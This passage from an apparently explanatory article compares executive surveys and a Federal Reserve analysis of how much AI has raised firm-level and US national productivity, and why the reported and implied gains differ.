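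The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, with 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer employees. About half of that gain would therefore come from employing fewer people, as it did at listed companies after 2022. Employees in the survey expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues were more positive. They answered around the end of 2025, so their figures for 2026 are expectations.

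| Average gain from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Revenue per employee, implied by their answers on revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Revenue-based TFP, implied by their answers | 0.5% | 1.5% |

These averages include firms that had not invested in AI. Among firms that had, Baslandze and colleagues found an implied gain in revenue per employee of 0.8% to 1.5% for 2025, depending on the sector.

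The results of the two surveys are closer than their averages suggest. At least half of the executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported no increase in output per worker for 2025, and the average was positive because a minority reported large increases. On the implied measure, between a tenth and a quarter of firms had any gain, close to the one in ten in the larger survey.

Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap between the reported and implied gains to a delay in sales, since staff may at first spend the time they save on learning and experimenting. As evidence, they note that the gain executives reported for 2025 and the revenue-based gain they expected for 2026 are both 1.8%.

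This match would also occur if executives overestimated AI's effect on output per worker by a constant amount. The gap between the reported and implied figures is 1.2 percentage points in both years. A year in which AI's benefits stop growing would help distinguish the two explanations, because the implied figure would catch up if sales were delayed, while a constant overestimate would leave the gap unchanged.

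The survey's wording may also contribute to the gap between the productivity gains executives reported and those implied by their answers on revenue and employment. Executives chose from ranges such as "little to no change", which Baslandze and colleagues counted as zero, and an increase of 1% to 5%, which they counted as 3%. If AI raised revenue by 0.8% and left employment unchanged, an executive could reasonably choose "little to no change" for both, which would imply no productivity gain. The same executive might choose 1% to 5% for output per worker while thinking mainly of the employees who use AI. Baslandze and colleagues found a similar gap using the top or bottom of each range instead of the midpoint, but this wouldn't correct for executives who had different groups of workers in mind for different questions.

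Both figures are also hard to check against company accounts. The executives' past forecasts of their firms' total sales growth were fairly accurate on average, but accounts don't record how much of that growth came from AI.

### National productivity

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge that AI's effect on US productivity growth has been small so far, and that most of the recent increase came before generative AI was widely used. Their analysis is mainly about generative AI, so it does not establish how much older machine learning contributed.

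AI can raise productivity at some firms and still have only a small national effect. Suppose companies producing a fifth of national output raised their productivity growth by 1.6 points a year, as in the later estimate for listed companies. If none of the gain came at the expense of rivals, national productivity growth would rise by about 0.3 points. It often changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons. Baslandze and colleagues weighted the executives' answers to represent the US economy, and the results imply a larger gain of 0.6% for 2025. Even if that estimate is correct, a gain in 2025 can't explain an increase in growth that began earlier.

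Some of the benefit may also appear in the accounts of the companies that sell AI. If a subscription saves a firm $10,000 a year and costs $9,000, the firm gains only $1,000 and the other $9,000 becomes the supplier's revenue. A study that compares AI users with other firms would not count the supplier's share, but national statistics would if the supplier is in the same country. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable part of the US software industry's output.

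They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They expect growth may increase over the next several years as more data centres open and firms learn to use AI better. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not reflect changes in how firms used AI in the second half of the year.
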